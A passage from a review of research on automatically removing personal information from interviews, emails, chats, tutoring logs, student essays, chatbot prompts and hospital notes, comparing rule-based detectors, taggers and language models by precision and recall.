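| One rewrite, short prompt | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Method of Staab and colleagues | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight attributes, GPT-4.1 | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
| AURA, extended list, GPT-4.1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0% |
| AURA, extended list, Qwen3.5 35B | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |

Presidio kept nearly all the information but left between half and three-quarters of the speakers identifiable. The detailed prompt protected people much less than the short one did, probably because it also included instructions on what to preserve.

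As in RAT-Bench, the list of attributes made a large difference. With the same eight attributes and the same model, AURA and the method of Staab and colleagues protected about the same number of people. AURA kept 6.4 points more information, but the 95% interval for that difference is 0.1 to 12.7, so the true advantage could be negligible. Extending the list for each interview reduced the number of people identified by all three attackers, with almost no further loss of information. Qwen3.5 is an open model, so an organisation could run this part of the process on its own computers.

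Li and colleagues also tried a method with a formal privacy guarantee. At its strictest setting, no attacker identified anyone, but the method also removed all of the information.

All 53 speakers, about 4% of the collection, were people an attacker had already identified, so the figures don't measure the risk for a typical interview. Even the best result, none out of 53, is compatible with a true rate of about 6%. Li and colleagues also warn that stronger attackers may find clues that these three missed.

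## Emails, tutoring sessions and group chats

Doctors and judges write for the record. People who send emails and chat messages write quickly, to somebody who already knows whom they mean. One of Mr Pell's colleagues might send this about the boy in the hospital note:

> hey jo, ruths lad still in hosp. pelly took him in fri

The message mentions four people, and none of the names has a capital letter. The apostrophe is missing from "ruths", "pelly" is a nickname, and "ruths lad" is a description that identifies someone only to a reader who knows Ruth.

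Small differences in typing can affect whether a detector finds a name. Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, give examples modelled on errors they saw in tutoring chats. Presidio finds the name in "hey Olivia" but not in "hey olivia", and in "Hi Alex," but not in "Hi Alex" without the comma.

Emails have headers, signatures and quoted replies, so one message can contain the names, phone numbers and words of people who did not send it. For *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024), a study of how grammar can reveal who wrote a text, researchers removed the headers, signatures and quoted replies from messages in the Enron corpus, the internal email of a bankrupt American energy company. A company that wants to share its email has to deal with those parts, because they contain much of the personal information. Even after every name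 is removed, a message's grammar may still reveal who wrote it.

### Synthetic messages: PRvL

In *PRvL*, Garza, Kotal and colleagues (2025) compared eight language models with a fine-tuned BERT tagger, using a large collection of synthetic texts called AI4Privacy. They describe the English training texts as emails, chat logs and customer-service records. The main test had 1,000 examples.

They adapted the language models in three ways:

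- Fine-tuning, in which the model trains on pairs of original and redacted texts.
- Instruction tuning, in which it trains on a smaller, selected set of examples, each with an instruction and demonstrations.
- Retrieval, which needs no training. For each new text, a program looks up similar texts with their redacted versions and adds them to the prompt.

Each cell in the table gives precision, then recall. An item counts as found if the model masked it under any label.

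| Model | Fine-tuned | Instruction-tuned | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT tagger | 0.907 / 0.982 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-Q1 | 0.963 / 0.978 | 0.973 / 0.981 | 0.628 / 0.521 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.915 / 0.969 | 0.975 / 0.962 | 0.827 / 0.717 |
| Mixtral | 0.940 / 0.957 | 0.937 / 0.834 | 0.803 / 0.776 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.429 / 0.689 | 0.942 / 0.909 | 0.751 / 0.657 |
| T5 | 0.727 / 0.830 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | – | – | 0.886 / 0.900 |
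| OpenAI o3 | – | – | 0.880 / 0.860 |
| FalconMamba | – | – | 0.688 / 0.443 |

The BERT tagger and the best language model were about equally good at finding personal information, missing 18 and 19 items in 1,000 respectively. The language model was more precise. For every 1,000 items to find, it wrongly masked about 27 others, while BERT wrongly masked about 101.

Garza and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning is the best way to adapt a model. It greatly helped the smallest Llama but lowered Mixtral's recall from 0.957 to 0.834. Some figures in the paper also contradict each other. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B has an accuracy of 0.983 in one table and 0.992 in another, so small differences deserve little weight.

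When the researchers tried a plain prompt without examples, the open models often failed to return a masked text. There are no recall figures for this prompt.

BERT's recall fell from 0.982 to 0.737 on English texts from another source, and the fine-tuned DeepSeek model's fell from 0.978 to 0.687. GPT-4 with retrieval did best, with a recall of 0.776 and a precision of 0.914, but it missed more than one item in five. High scores on synthetic text are therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will work on real emails.

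The language models did much better in Spanish and Italian, even though they had trained only on English. In Italian, the fine-tuned DeepSeek model reached 0.989 recall and 0.996 precision. BERT's recall was 0.915, but more than two-thirds of what it masked was not personal information. Some of these texts came from English templates, which may be why they were easier than the new English texts.

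The 28 labels include titles and a person's sex, but not jobs, relationships or descriptions of other people, so a model could mask "ruth", leave "lad" and still get a perfect score.

### A redaction bot on Discord

In *A Comparative Study of Light-Weight Language Models for PII Masking*, Acharya and Shrestha (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B and the much smaller T5-small on synthetic data, then tried them on live conversation. The training data was an earlier version of AI4Privacy, with its 225 labels merged into 24. These include gender, titles and organisations, but again no jobs, relationships or descriptions.

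They first checked the data with pattern rules and found 1,150 items that its creators had left unmasked, including 558 email addresses. That is a small number compared with the roughly 385,000 masks in the training texts. But pattern rules can find only items with a regular form, so this check would not have found unmasked names.

On 1,000 test examples, the better of two Mistral models had a precision of 0.963 and a recall of 0.918, and T5 had a precision of 0.891 and a recall of 0.910. The other Mistral model got stuck in loops and wrote 42% more text than it should have, which cut its precision to 0.647. Three training runs of T5 gave almost identical results.

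Acharya and Shrestha describe both models as comparable to frontier language models, but they ran no frontier model themselves. They took scores from PRvL, which used a different version of the data and different labels. They left out PRvL's BERT tagger, which had the highest recall in that paper. Their own named-entity baseline was spaCy's smallest English model, which found about 6% of the items. That model has no categories for email addresses or passwords, so this was hardly a fair test.

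They then connected both models to a bot on Discord, a group-chat service, and tested them on messages from a small group of users. T5 took 1.46 seconds per message and had an accuracy of 0.788, down from about 0.97 on the test set. Mistral took 15.6 seconds and had an accuracy of 0.876. Acharya and Shrestha suggest that Mistral handles slang and irregular grammar better because it learned from so much web text.

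They give neither recall nor the number of messages, and they don't explain what counts as accurate in a live chat. If they counted every word, a bot that did nothing might well have scored higher than T5, as it probably would have scored higher than GPT-3.5 on the Jordanian summaries. If they counted messages, T5 got about one in five wrong and Mistral one in eight, but an error could be either a leaked phone number or a joke masked unnecessarily.

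They consider 15.6 seconds too slow for live moderation and suggest using Mistral to clean stored logs instead. Their hardware, two Tesla T4 graphics cards, may partly explain the delay. Garza and colleagues used more powerful cards and measured 1.6 seconds for 150 tokens from Llama 3.1 8B, a model about the same size as Mistral.

### Why BLEU cannot replace recall

Acharya and Shrestha call Mistral's BLEU score of 0.911 a new record, just above the 0.908 of PRvL's best model. But Mistral missed 82 items in 1,000 on Acharya and Shrestha's test, while the PRvL model missed 19 in 1,000 on PRvL's test.

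In these two studies, BLEU compares a model's output with a correctly redacted version of the text:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the output that also occur in the correct version, and BP is a penalty for output that is too short. As with accuracy, every ordinary word a model leaves unchanged raises its score.

If a program returns a 100-word message unchanged, and the message contains four widely spaced personal words, 96 of the 100 single words still match the reference, as do 91 of 99 pairs, 86 of 98 triples and 81 of 97 four-word sequences. The program's BLEU score is about 0.90, although its recall is 0.

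Another program might mask all four words but write "[NAME]" where the correct version has "[GIVENNAME1]". Its BLEU score would also be 0.90, and its recall would be 1. In PRvL, retrieval raised GPT-4's BLEU score from 0.325 to 0.900. Part of that improvement may come from better label matching, because the retrieved examples show the model which labels to write.

The AI4Privacy texts contain far more personal information than this message, so a program that left them unchanged would score lower. Even there, overlap with the correct version is a poor measure of how much personal information a program removes. In PRvL, T5 had the highest score for matching single words, 0.940, but its recall was only 0.830. The instruction-tuned DeepSeek model scored 0.915 and had a recall of 0.981.

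### Student essays and English lessons

In *Enhancing the De-identification of Personally Identifiable Information in Educational Data* (first posted in January 2025), Ji, Shen and colleagues used real student writing from an online course on critical thinking through design. They looked for students' names, personal web addresses, email addresses and phone numbers, but did not count jobs, relationships or descriptions of other people.

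They first prompted GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, with three worked examples to copy the text and put special symbols around each item of personal information, which a program then extracted. They also fine-tuned the model on 5,672 texts. In a third test, another fine-tuned copy checked each item in context and decided whether it was personal, either immediately or after writing out its reasoning.

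The test set had 13,613 texts and 2,893 items. A detector had to match an item exactly.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Items missed | Wrong detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio, standard tagger | 0.151 | 0.710 | 838 | 11,597 |
| Presidio, larger tagger | 0.209 | 0.837 | 472 | 9,153 |
| Azure | 0.246 | 0.921 | 228 | 8,160 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 0.659 | 0.778 | 642 | 1,163 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.604 | 0.959 | 119 | 1,817 |
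| Fine-tuned, with check | 0.889 | 0.802 | 572 | 289 |
| Fine-tuned, with reasoned check | 0.760 | 0.865 | 391 | 790 |

With only a prompt, GPT-4o-mini missed nearly three times as many items as Azure. Fine-tuning cut the number it missed by four-fifths, so most of the fine-tuned model's advantage in recall came from training on texts labeled the same way as the test texts.

As in Dresden and Alberta, the labels explain much of the difference in precision. Only students' names were labelled as personal, but Presidio and Azure look for anyone's name.

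The second check was costly. Without reasoning, it removed 1,528 wrong detections but also put 453 real items back into the text. Ji and colleagues also report F5, a version of F1 that gives much more weight to recall:

F5 = 26 × precision × recall / (25 × precision + recall)

On this measure, the fine-tuned model scored 0.938, Azure 0.833 and the fine-tuned model with the unreasoned check 0.805. A university that mainly wants to avoid leaks should leave out the check. One that replaces names with invented ones might want to keep it, because a wrong detection can turn the "Newton method" into the "David method".

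Other researchers found the opposite with prompted models, which caught most of the personal information but also removed a lot of text that wasn't personal. Singhal, Zambrano and colleagues (2024), in *De-Identifying Student Personally Identifying Information with GPT-4*, report a precision of only 0.526. Ji and colleagues cite a later study of forum posts in which GPT-4o and two Llama models all had an average recall above 0.9, but precision ranged from 0.262 to 0.579. The studies also used different prompts and labels, so GPT-4o-mini's smaller size may not be why it missed so much.

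Ji and colleagues estimate that fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini cost nearly 90% less to run than Azure. A university would also have to pay somebody to label the personal information in the training texts.

To test for bias, the team compared recall across names from ten groups (two genders in each of five world regions). They took 260 online chats between English teachers and their students, in which placeholders had replaced the names, and inserted each group's names into 26 of them. They found that the fine-tuned model performed consistently across the groups, with less cultural bias than Presidio and Azure. After more training on a small sample of the chats, it had a precision of 0.971 and a recall of 0.990.

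The names were unusually tidy, however. The team excluded names with non-English characters, and in their example a teacher greets a student with "Hi there John Doe". The test did not measure bias in finding names like "José" or nicknames in lower case.

### Maths tutoring

Zhou and colleagues compared Presidio with newer language models on 1,000 sessions from an American tutoring platform. The platform had already redacted the sessions, using Presidio with some rules of its own. It had wrongly removed something from nearly two-thirds of the messages it redacted. In one, it had apparently masked the decimal places in the answer to a division as a driving licence number. It had also missed personal information in 201 messages, including names in 159 of them.

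The researchers did not have the original messages, so a language model judged from the context which redactions were correct, looked for missed items and filled the gaps with invented details. Three researchers checked its work on 100 sessions and revised the prompt before running it on the rest. Because this answer key depends on a language model's judgement, it may favour language models. An item that both Presidio and the model overlooked would count as ordinary text.

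The basic prompt listed the types of personal information to find. Another version also told the model whether each message came from a part of the session that was mostly maths.

| Detector | Precision, basic | Recall, basic | Precision, maths marked | Recall, maths marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio, standard tagger | 0.254 | 0.747 | – | – |
| Presidio, larger tagger | 0.230 | 0.781 | – | – |
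| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.887 | 0.760 | 0.888 | 0.764 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.848 | 0.771 | – | – |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.911 | 0.730 | 0.934 | 0.730 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.759 | 0.707 | 0.800 | 0.720 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.831 | 0.620 | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.732 | 0.578 | – | – |

No language model had a higher recall than Presidio with the larger tagger, and every detector missed more than a fifth of the items of personal information. The language models were much better at leaving ordinary text alone.

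Changing Presidio's settings would remove much of that advantage. Of the standard Presidio's 4,358 wrong detections, 3,386 were labelled as dates and 344 as driving licences. In a maths lesson, a fraction such as 4/12 looks like a date. The test contained only three real dates and two real licences, so a user could switch off both types and miss very little personal information. By the published counts, this would raise Presidio's precision from 0.25 to about 0.70, which is close to GPT-5.2's with the basic prompt but well below that of Gemini and Claude Opus.

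Most of the gain came from the basic prompt, although Zhou and colleagues emphasise the value of telling the model about the maths. Marking the maths raised Gemini 3 Pro's F1 only from 0.818 to 0.821. A third prompt, with a general warning about maths, lowered both precision and recall for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus.

Recall also varied widely between types of personal information, which the overall scores don't show. The published precision figures and error counts imply that Gemini 3 Pro, with the maths marked, found about 82% of names and the standard Presidio about 80%. But Gemini found only about 36% of locations, compared with 68% for Presidio. In the mathematical parts of sessions, recall across all types was 0.618 for Gemini and 0.720 for Presidio. Word problems often include invented people, and Gemini may have mistaken some real names for invented ones.

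The labels include schools, year groups, courses and nationalities, but no relationships, jobs or descriptions.

### Email

There seems to be no good published comparison of prompted language models with named-entity detectors on real email, whether from the Enron corpus, the German CodE Alltag corpus or customer support. PRvL comes closest, but its messages are synthetic and it does not report results for emails separately from other texts.

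The best recent evidence on real email covers only taggers. In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) fine-tuned three of them using a sample of 175,000 emails from CodE Alltag, a collection of about 1.5 million German emails. They trained on 60% of the sample and tested on 20%, and repeated this five times with different splits. The best tagger had a precision of 0.943 and a recall of 0.937, and the weakest had 0.925 and 0.916.

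These scores give each of 14 categories equal weight, however common it is, so they do not show what share of all the personal information the taggers found. Few organisations could reproduce them, since each round used about 105,000 marked emails for training. Saha and colleagues' paper does not list the categories, but earlier work on the corpus marked names, places, phone numbers, dates and similar strings, so the scores probably don't measure how well the taggers find relationships or descriptions.

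Email threads also make it harder to hide every mention of a person. Someone may be "pelly" in one message, "Mr Pell" in a quoted reply and "the head" in a third. In *CEREC*, Dakle and Moldovan (2021) linked such mentions in 6,001 Enron threads, which average about six messages each. The best of the four systems they tested found and linked mentions with an F1 of only 0.592. They did not test redaction, and current language models may well do better.

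## Messages to chatbots: relationship words and personal disclosures

People who ask a chatbot for advice often write about somebody else, as in this invented message:

> My sister, who teaches the only Year 2 class in the village, keeps telling the parents about my divorce. How do I ask her to stop without starting a row at Mum's?

(Year 2 is the English school year for six- and seven-year-olds.) The message names nobody, but anyone who knows which village it is can name the sister, and through her the writer. A detector that removed every role noun would send the chatbot this instead:

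> My [REMOVED], who teaches the only Year 2 class in the village, keeps telling the [REMOVED] about my divorce. How do I ask her to stop without starting a row at [REMOVED]'s?

The message no longer shows whether the problem is with a relative, a friend or a colleague, and the sister is still just as easy to find. "My sister, who is a teacher" would work much better because it keeps the context needed to answer and could describe a great many women.

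### When a role word identifies someone

A role noun such as "teacher" identifies a person if few people fit it, which depends on the rest of the text and on what the reader already knows. A user might write that their sister teaches the only Year 2 class in her village. If her county has 400 Year 2 teachers and 40 of them fit that description, the message narrows the choice to those 40, and a reader who also knows the village can identify the sister. No single word in the description narrows the choice this far, so a detector that checks one word at a time has nothing obvious to flag.

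Relationship words such as "sister", "boss" and "neighbour" describe someone's connection to the writer. To a stranger, "my sister" could be almost any woman, but to someone who knows the writer it may fit only one. A chatbot company that holds the writer's name and email address is closer to the second kind of reader. Unlike a relationship word, a job title can identify someone without any knowledge of the writer, as "the headmaster of Colby School" does.

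Finding relationship words is easier than deciding which ones to remove. The Berlin tests on discharge summaries showed that a tagger can learn to find nearly every mention of a relative, but in a request for advice, most mentions of relatives have to stay in the text.

### Disclosures in Reddit posts

Dou, Krsek and colleagues sorted personal disclosures into 19 categories in *Reducing Privacy Risks in Online Self-Disclosures with Language Models*, first posted in 2023. The categories include husband or boyfriend, wife or girlfriend, family, and occupation. The researchers marked about 4,800 phrases in Reddit posts and fine-tuned a language model to find such phrases. The model reached an F1 of just over 65%, with credit for finding part of a phrase. A current model may do better.

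Of the people who tried the detector, 82% viewed it positively. Their comments led the researchers to add a second step that makes a disclosure vaguer instead of deleting it, so that "Im 16F" becomes "I'm a teenage girl". The researchers also trained a model to rate how much each disclosure matters to understanding the post, to help writers decide which to change.

The scheme is about what writers reveal about themselves. "My divorce" is plainly a self-disclosure, but the sister's job is a fact about someone other than the writer, so the scheme covers it only as a detail of the writer's family.

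Several of the same researchers later studied how such a tool could help people decide what to post. *Measuring, Modeling, and Helping People Account for Privacy Risks in Online Self-Disclosures* (Krsek, Kabra and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the tool has to consider where somebody is posting, what people normally disclose there and which threats that person faces. It should also explain why it flagged something. A fixed list of categories can't account for context, so it would treat the sentence about the sister the same way in a large international forum, where it might be harmless, as in the village's own group, where it might be disastrous.

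### What people tell chatbots, and about whom

In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) sampled 5,000 conversations in English from WildChat, with no more than one from each internet address. WildChat is a public collection of one million real conversations, whose creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to share what they wrote. Mireshghallah and colleagues ran Azure's detector on the sample and had GPT-4 label the tasks and any sensitive topics.

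Azure found personal information in more than 70% of the queries, although WildChat's creators had already cleaned it with Presidio. The rate was 48% for translation requests and 16% for code editing, where users may not think they are disclosing anything.

The 70% does not measure how many people exposed someone, because Azure labelled pieces of program code as web addresses and flagged many names in stories. The strings it labelled as international bank account numbers were all something else, mostly access tokens for online services, which are also worth protecting. The researchers dropped Azure's passport category because of errors, even though one string in it was a real passport number.

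Many of the published examples, in which the researchers altered names and other details, reveal information about people other than the user. A professor asking a chatbot for a recommendation letter gave a student's mark. A businessman gave the price a named contact had agreed to. Another user complained that his girlfriend had posted a video with a boy, and one felt lonely because their parents were divorcing. The last two messages contain no names, so a named-entity detector would have little to find.

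It is unclear how common such messages are. The researchers asked GPT-4 who was involved in each disclosure, but they give percentages only for topics. Hobbies and habits came up in 8.7% of conversations, health in 4.1%, and politics and religion in 0.7%. To check the labels, they read 20 conversations that GPT-4 had assigned to each topic and found 87% of the labels correct on average. This check measures precision, so it can't show how many conversations about relatives or illnesses GPT-4 missed.

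For many of the sensitive topics, Azure flagged personal information in only a minority of the conversations. Mireshghallah and colleagues conclude that detecting personal information is not enough to protect users. They are right that a name detector won't flag a description of someone's drug use, but a sensitive message doesn't necessarily identify its sender. One user asked about the minimum age for taking steroids in Estonia. That question could embarrass the user only if somebody could work out who asked it.

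WildChat may also be unusual. People could use it without an account, and the researchers suspect that some chose it for requests that might have got them banned elsewhere.

### Real sisters and fictional ones

Fiction makes personal disclosures harder to identify. In a random sample of WildChat without the limit on IP addresses, writing stories was the most common task because of a small number of heavy users. The stories contain many names, ages and places. Mireshghallah and colleagues think it is very difficult to tell whether a user has put real people into a story, especially people the user knows. A detector has the same difficulty telling whether "my sister" in a request for a short story refers to a real person.

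*Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) uses a model to search for personal disclosures in WildChat and another collection of real chats. The model is told to extract only what users disclose about themselves, because so many of the other people in the chats are fictional. For test prompts known to contain genuine disclosures, the model may extract facts about anyone. The narrower rule avoids counting a fictional character's love life as a leak, but it also excludes real details such as a sister's job, so research that relies on it will undercount what users reveal about their families and colleagues.

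### Rescriber

A tool can show the writer what it has found instead of cleaning the message automatically. In *Rescriber*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a browser extension that does this for ChatGPT. When the user stops typing, a language model searches the message for personal information and returns a list of strings, each with its type, which the extension highlights. The user can leave each string as it is, replace it with a placeholder such as "[NAME1]", or ask the model for something more general. If ChatGPT uses a placeholder in its answer, the extension puts the original back before the user reads it.

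The developers tried GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o shows what a large model can do, but it doesn't keep a message private because the message has to be sent to OpenAI's servers. Llama 3 8B is small enough to run on a recent laptop.

Rescriber's prompt lists 13 types of information, including names, places, organisations, health and finances, but not jobs or family relationships. (Krčo and colleagues used a version with 20 types in their attack tests.) Rescriber often produces role nouns. For example, its developers show it generalising "Alex" to "my colleague". This is sensible if the writer has many colleagues, but it shows that the tool is designed to treat role nouns as safe replacements for names.

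The prompt also includes an instruction to look for real people outside a public context. "Taylor Swift" can usually stay, but "Sam Altman" should be flagged if he is emailing a colleague. Under the same instruction, a detail is "okay if not uniquely identifiable". This presumably means the model should flag such details too, but the wording could lead a model to ignore them. The rule that each item be as short as possible suits names and numbers but would break up the description of the sister's class.

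The developers tested both versions and Presidio on 240 texts from AI4Privacy, the synthetic collection that Garza and colleagues also used. They converted its labels to Rescriber's types, and two of the developers checked the results. The F1 scores in the table are calculated from the average precision and recall.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescriber with GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
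| Rescriber with Llama 3 8B | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Presidio | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Llama outperforms Presidio on precision and F1 but not on recall, although Zhou, Wu and colleagues write that both versions outperform Presidio. Llama missed 37% of the personal information and Presidio missed 32%, a difference that could be chance. Llama's advantage is that it highlights far fewer ordinary words.

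### How people used it

Twelve American ChatGPT users who had said they worried about privacy tried both versions without knowing which model was which. Each worked on one task from the researchers (answering an email, analysing a table of data or thanking a therapist) and one prompt of their own. They could repeat a task as often as they liked, and 84% of their attempts led to an answer they found satisfactory.

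In those attempts, users of the GPT-4o version replaced or generalised an average of 8.0 items, compared with 4.1 for users of the Llama version. They gave the two versions similar ratings. None of the differences was statistically significant, but a study of 12 people could have missed real ones. The similar ratings are more worrying, because the Llama version led people to remove only about half as much. Users could see what it highlighted but often did not know what it had missed. The researchers warn of a false sense of privacy and suggest showing users the findings of several models, so that disagreements reveal what a model missed.

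When participants did notice that a version had missed something, they reacted badly. One said of such a version, "It loses all of its reputability with me right away." They were much more tolerant of unnecessary highlights, and the researchers conclude that recall matters more than precision for this kind of tool.

That conclusion depends on the user making the final decision. A user can dismiss an unnecessary highlight in a moment, but an automatic system that makes the same mistake deletes part of the request. Participants might also have been less patient if Rescriber had highlighted every "sister", "boss" and "mum", but it had no category for relatives or jobs.

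Some comments show participants judging how many other people a description fits. One participant was surprised that the tool had flagged the bookshop chain Barnes & Noble, then realised there were few branches in the area mentioned in the prompt. Another learned from the tool to hide "polyvagal therapist", and later did so even when the tool failed to flag the phrase. A therapist with an unusual speciality may be the only one in town, so the full phrase can reveal much more about who someone is than "therapist" alone.

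A third participant had already been disguising people by changing the words for their roles. When asking about an employee who had had a baby, the participant called the employee a "friend". That protects the employee, but it could lead to bad advice if the question is about leave or pay.

Generalisation was less predictable than replacement, and people used it less. GPT-4o changed "KCMO" (Kansas City, Missouri) to "major city in Midwest" on one attempt and "my city" on another. One user rejected a suggestion that changed "downtown Troy" to "State Park". Sanitising a message often harmed the answer less than people expected. One participant removed health information and expected a vaguer answer, but found the new one very similar. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, also rated most answers to the edited prompts about as good as answers to the originals, except for the data table, where the many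 placeholders seemed to make the model's answers worse.

The study provides little evidence about messages like the one about the sister. Participants mentioned using ChatGPT for legal questions about family matters, among other things, but many did not want to share such prompts in a recorded session and brought less personal ones. Participants removed an average of 1.3 items from their own prompts, compared with 30 from the data table.

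### Does the answer depend on it?

*CAPID* (2026) describes a small, locally run model that identifies the type of each piece of personal information and judges whether it is relevant to the user's question. Existing datasets did not mark relevance, so the developers used language models to write training examples. They report that the fine-tuned model located personal details, classified them and judged their relevance much better than existing methods, and that answers remained more useful after anonymisation.

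Relevance is a good reason to keep "sister", and it would also justify removing "the only Year 2 class in the village" when that phrase has no bearing on the question. But if a parent in the village wants to move a child away from this teacher, the lack of another Year 2 class is relevant, so a filter based only on relevance would keep the phrase even though it helps identify the teacher. A generalisation such as "a small school with one class per year" would give the chatbot the same information without pointing so directly to one teacher.

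*SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) applies a similar idea to places. The program runs on the user's device and replaces personal details with invented ones of the same type. It leaves "Wyoming" unchanged in a question about the state's tax benefits but replaces it in "Revanth lives in Wyoming". For requests such as finding a restaurant near a street address, it changes the house number slightly and keeps the area. If the message mentions certain sensitive subjects, such as abortion or domestic violence, it replaces everything it has detected.

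The program also checks for ten risky combinations of details, such as postcode, date of birth and gender. If it finds one, it warns the user and replaces all the details in the combination. This comes closer than a simple list of types to measuring how many people fit a description. But the program mainly looks for names, places, organisations and strings with a regular form, so it would probably send the message about the sister unchanged. Substitutes would not work well in that message anyway, because replacing "sister" with "landlady" would change the problem the user describes, unlike replacing a first name with "Ashley".

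Jathanna reports an F1 of 98.87% on 1,124 queries, but he chose some of the detection thresholds using the same queries, which he acknowledges may have inflated the score. In another test, a language model could not recover any of the original details from 100 queries in which invented values had replaced them. The test did not measure whether a reader could identify someone from the unchanged parts of the message.

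*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) used synthetic conversations based on known profiles to check what a model inferred about each user. In these conversations, ordinary exchanges could reveal sensitive personal information without any explicit identifiers. Two conversations that disclosed a similar range of facts could also carry different risks, so the number of highlighted phrases is a poor guide to how exposed someone is.

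### The case for letting the user choose

The writer usually has information that no detector has, such as how small the village is, who might see the message and what would happen if the sister found out. People also differ in what they want to hide. In the Rescriber study, one participant was happy to hide health details in the letter to the therapist, while another thought this would make the letter too generic. *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026) argues that AI systems cannot reliably determine which parts of a person's experience are relevant, so users should decide what to share and which parts of it should shape the answer.

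But users are not always good judges of what identifies someone. Several of Rescriber's participants thought hiding one or two details was enough, and one believed it was enough to change either height or weight. Students in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) likewise saw less risk in sharing only partial information about individuals. The message about the sister contains only partial information. The students tended to disclose whatever they thought the chatbot needed, and the effort of protecting information also affected their decisions.

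A user who accepts the risk of revealing a divorce is also deciding for the sister mentioned in the message, who hasn't agreed to appear in it. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) notes that people may reveal details about friends and relatives without their knowledge or consent. It calls for developers and other companies to act rather than leave all the responsibility to users. The students sometimes treated information differently depending on whom it belonged to, so some users do consider other people's privacy, but a tool can't depend on them doing so.

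The co-design study suggests that a chatbot could point out when a disclosure might identify or expose another person, and offer alternatives to sharing everything or nothing. For the message about the sister, a good warning would highlight "the only Year 2 class in the village", explain that the phrase describes one person, and suggest "a teacher" as a replacement. It would leave "sister" and "Mum" alone. To test whether a model can do this, researchers would need messages in which annotators had marked the same role nouns as identifying in some contexts and harmless in others.

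## Local, distilled and combined systems: accuracy against cost

A hospital with millions of notes cannot check each one before sending it, as a chatbot user can with a single message. The law or the hospital's own rules may also forbid it to send the notes to another company's servers. Providers of large remote models also charge for every input and output token.

Developers have tried three ways to avoid this problem. Some fine-tune a medium-sized model that the hospital can run itself. Others have a large model label several thousand notes and then train a small tagger on those labels, which is called distillation. A third group runs several detectors on the hospital's own computers, usually pattern rules, a named-entity detector and a local language model, and removes whatever any of them finds.

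### Fine-tuning on emergency notes in Bordeaux

Dorémus, Russon and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification*, used notes typed by triage nurses in the emergency department of Bordeaux University Hospital. The notes average about 440 characters and are full of abbreviations. The team first tried three open models with a prompt alone and got no useful results.

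They then fine-tuned the models on 6,097 marked notes, about half of them found with filters and keyword searches so that the models would see many kinds of identifier. The test set was 3,000 other notes chosen at random, 935 of which contained personal information. The models learned to return each note with its identifiers replaced by a placeholder, or just the word "ANONYMOUS" if there was nothing to remove.

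| Model | Precision | Recall | Share of the 935 notes fully cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.972 | 0.963 | 0.933 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.960 | 0.804 | 0.689 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 0.985 | 0.766 | 0.642 |

Mixtral is by far the largest of the three but had the lowest recall, possibly because the team had to compress it more heavily to fit it on their hardware.

Mistral left identifying information in 63 notes. In 29 of them, it returned "ANONYMOUS" and so missed every identifier. Most of the misses were places, especially the names of clinics and social services, which nurses often abbreviate. Only four notes still contained a person's name, and only one of those names was a patient's.

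The study has no named-entity detector for comparison. On i2b2, a fine-tuned RoBERTa reached about the same recall as Mistral in this study, so a much smaller tagger might have done as well with the same 6,097 notes. The team also used scores on the test notes to decide when to stop training, which may have slightly inflated Mistral's results.

Dorémus and colleagues trained the model on four A100 data-centre cards, but they say a graphics card with 16 GB of memory is generally enough to run models of this size. They do not report speed. They cannot share the fine-tuned model because someone might be able to extract real patient notes from it, so another hospital would have to label the personal information in its own notes to train one.

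### Distilling Gemini into a small tagger

Distillation removes most of that marking. In *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label about 13,000 notes from Stanford's hospitals, then trained DeBERTa v3 on the labels. This tagger has 184 million parameters, about a fortieth the size of Mistral 7B. Because it outputs labels rather than text, it cannot reproduce its training notes, and the team has released it.

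They tested both models on SHIELD, a new collection of 1,381 short notes chosen to cover a wide range of patients and note types. The released version contains invented identifiers. Two people reviewed each note, starting from a language model's suggestions, so any personal information that all three missed counts as ordinary text. An identifier counts as found if the model being tested covered at least 80% of its characters.

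| Category | Items | Gemini precision | Gemini recall | DeBERTa precision | DeBERTa recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 3,547 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Names of staff | 2,598 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Names of patients, relatives and others | 1,031 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Hospitals and other organisations | 922 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Identification numbers | 728 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
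| Phone numbers | 513 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Addresses and places | 445 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Ages | 363 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Email and web addresses | 82 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

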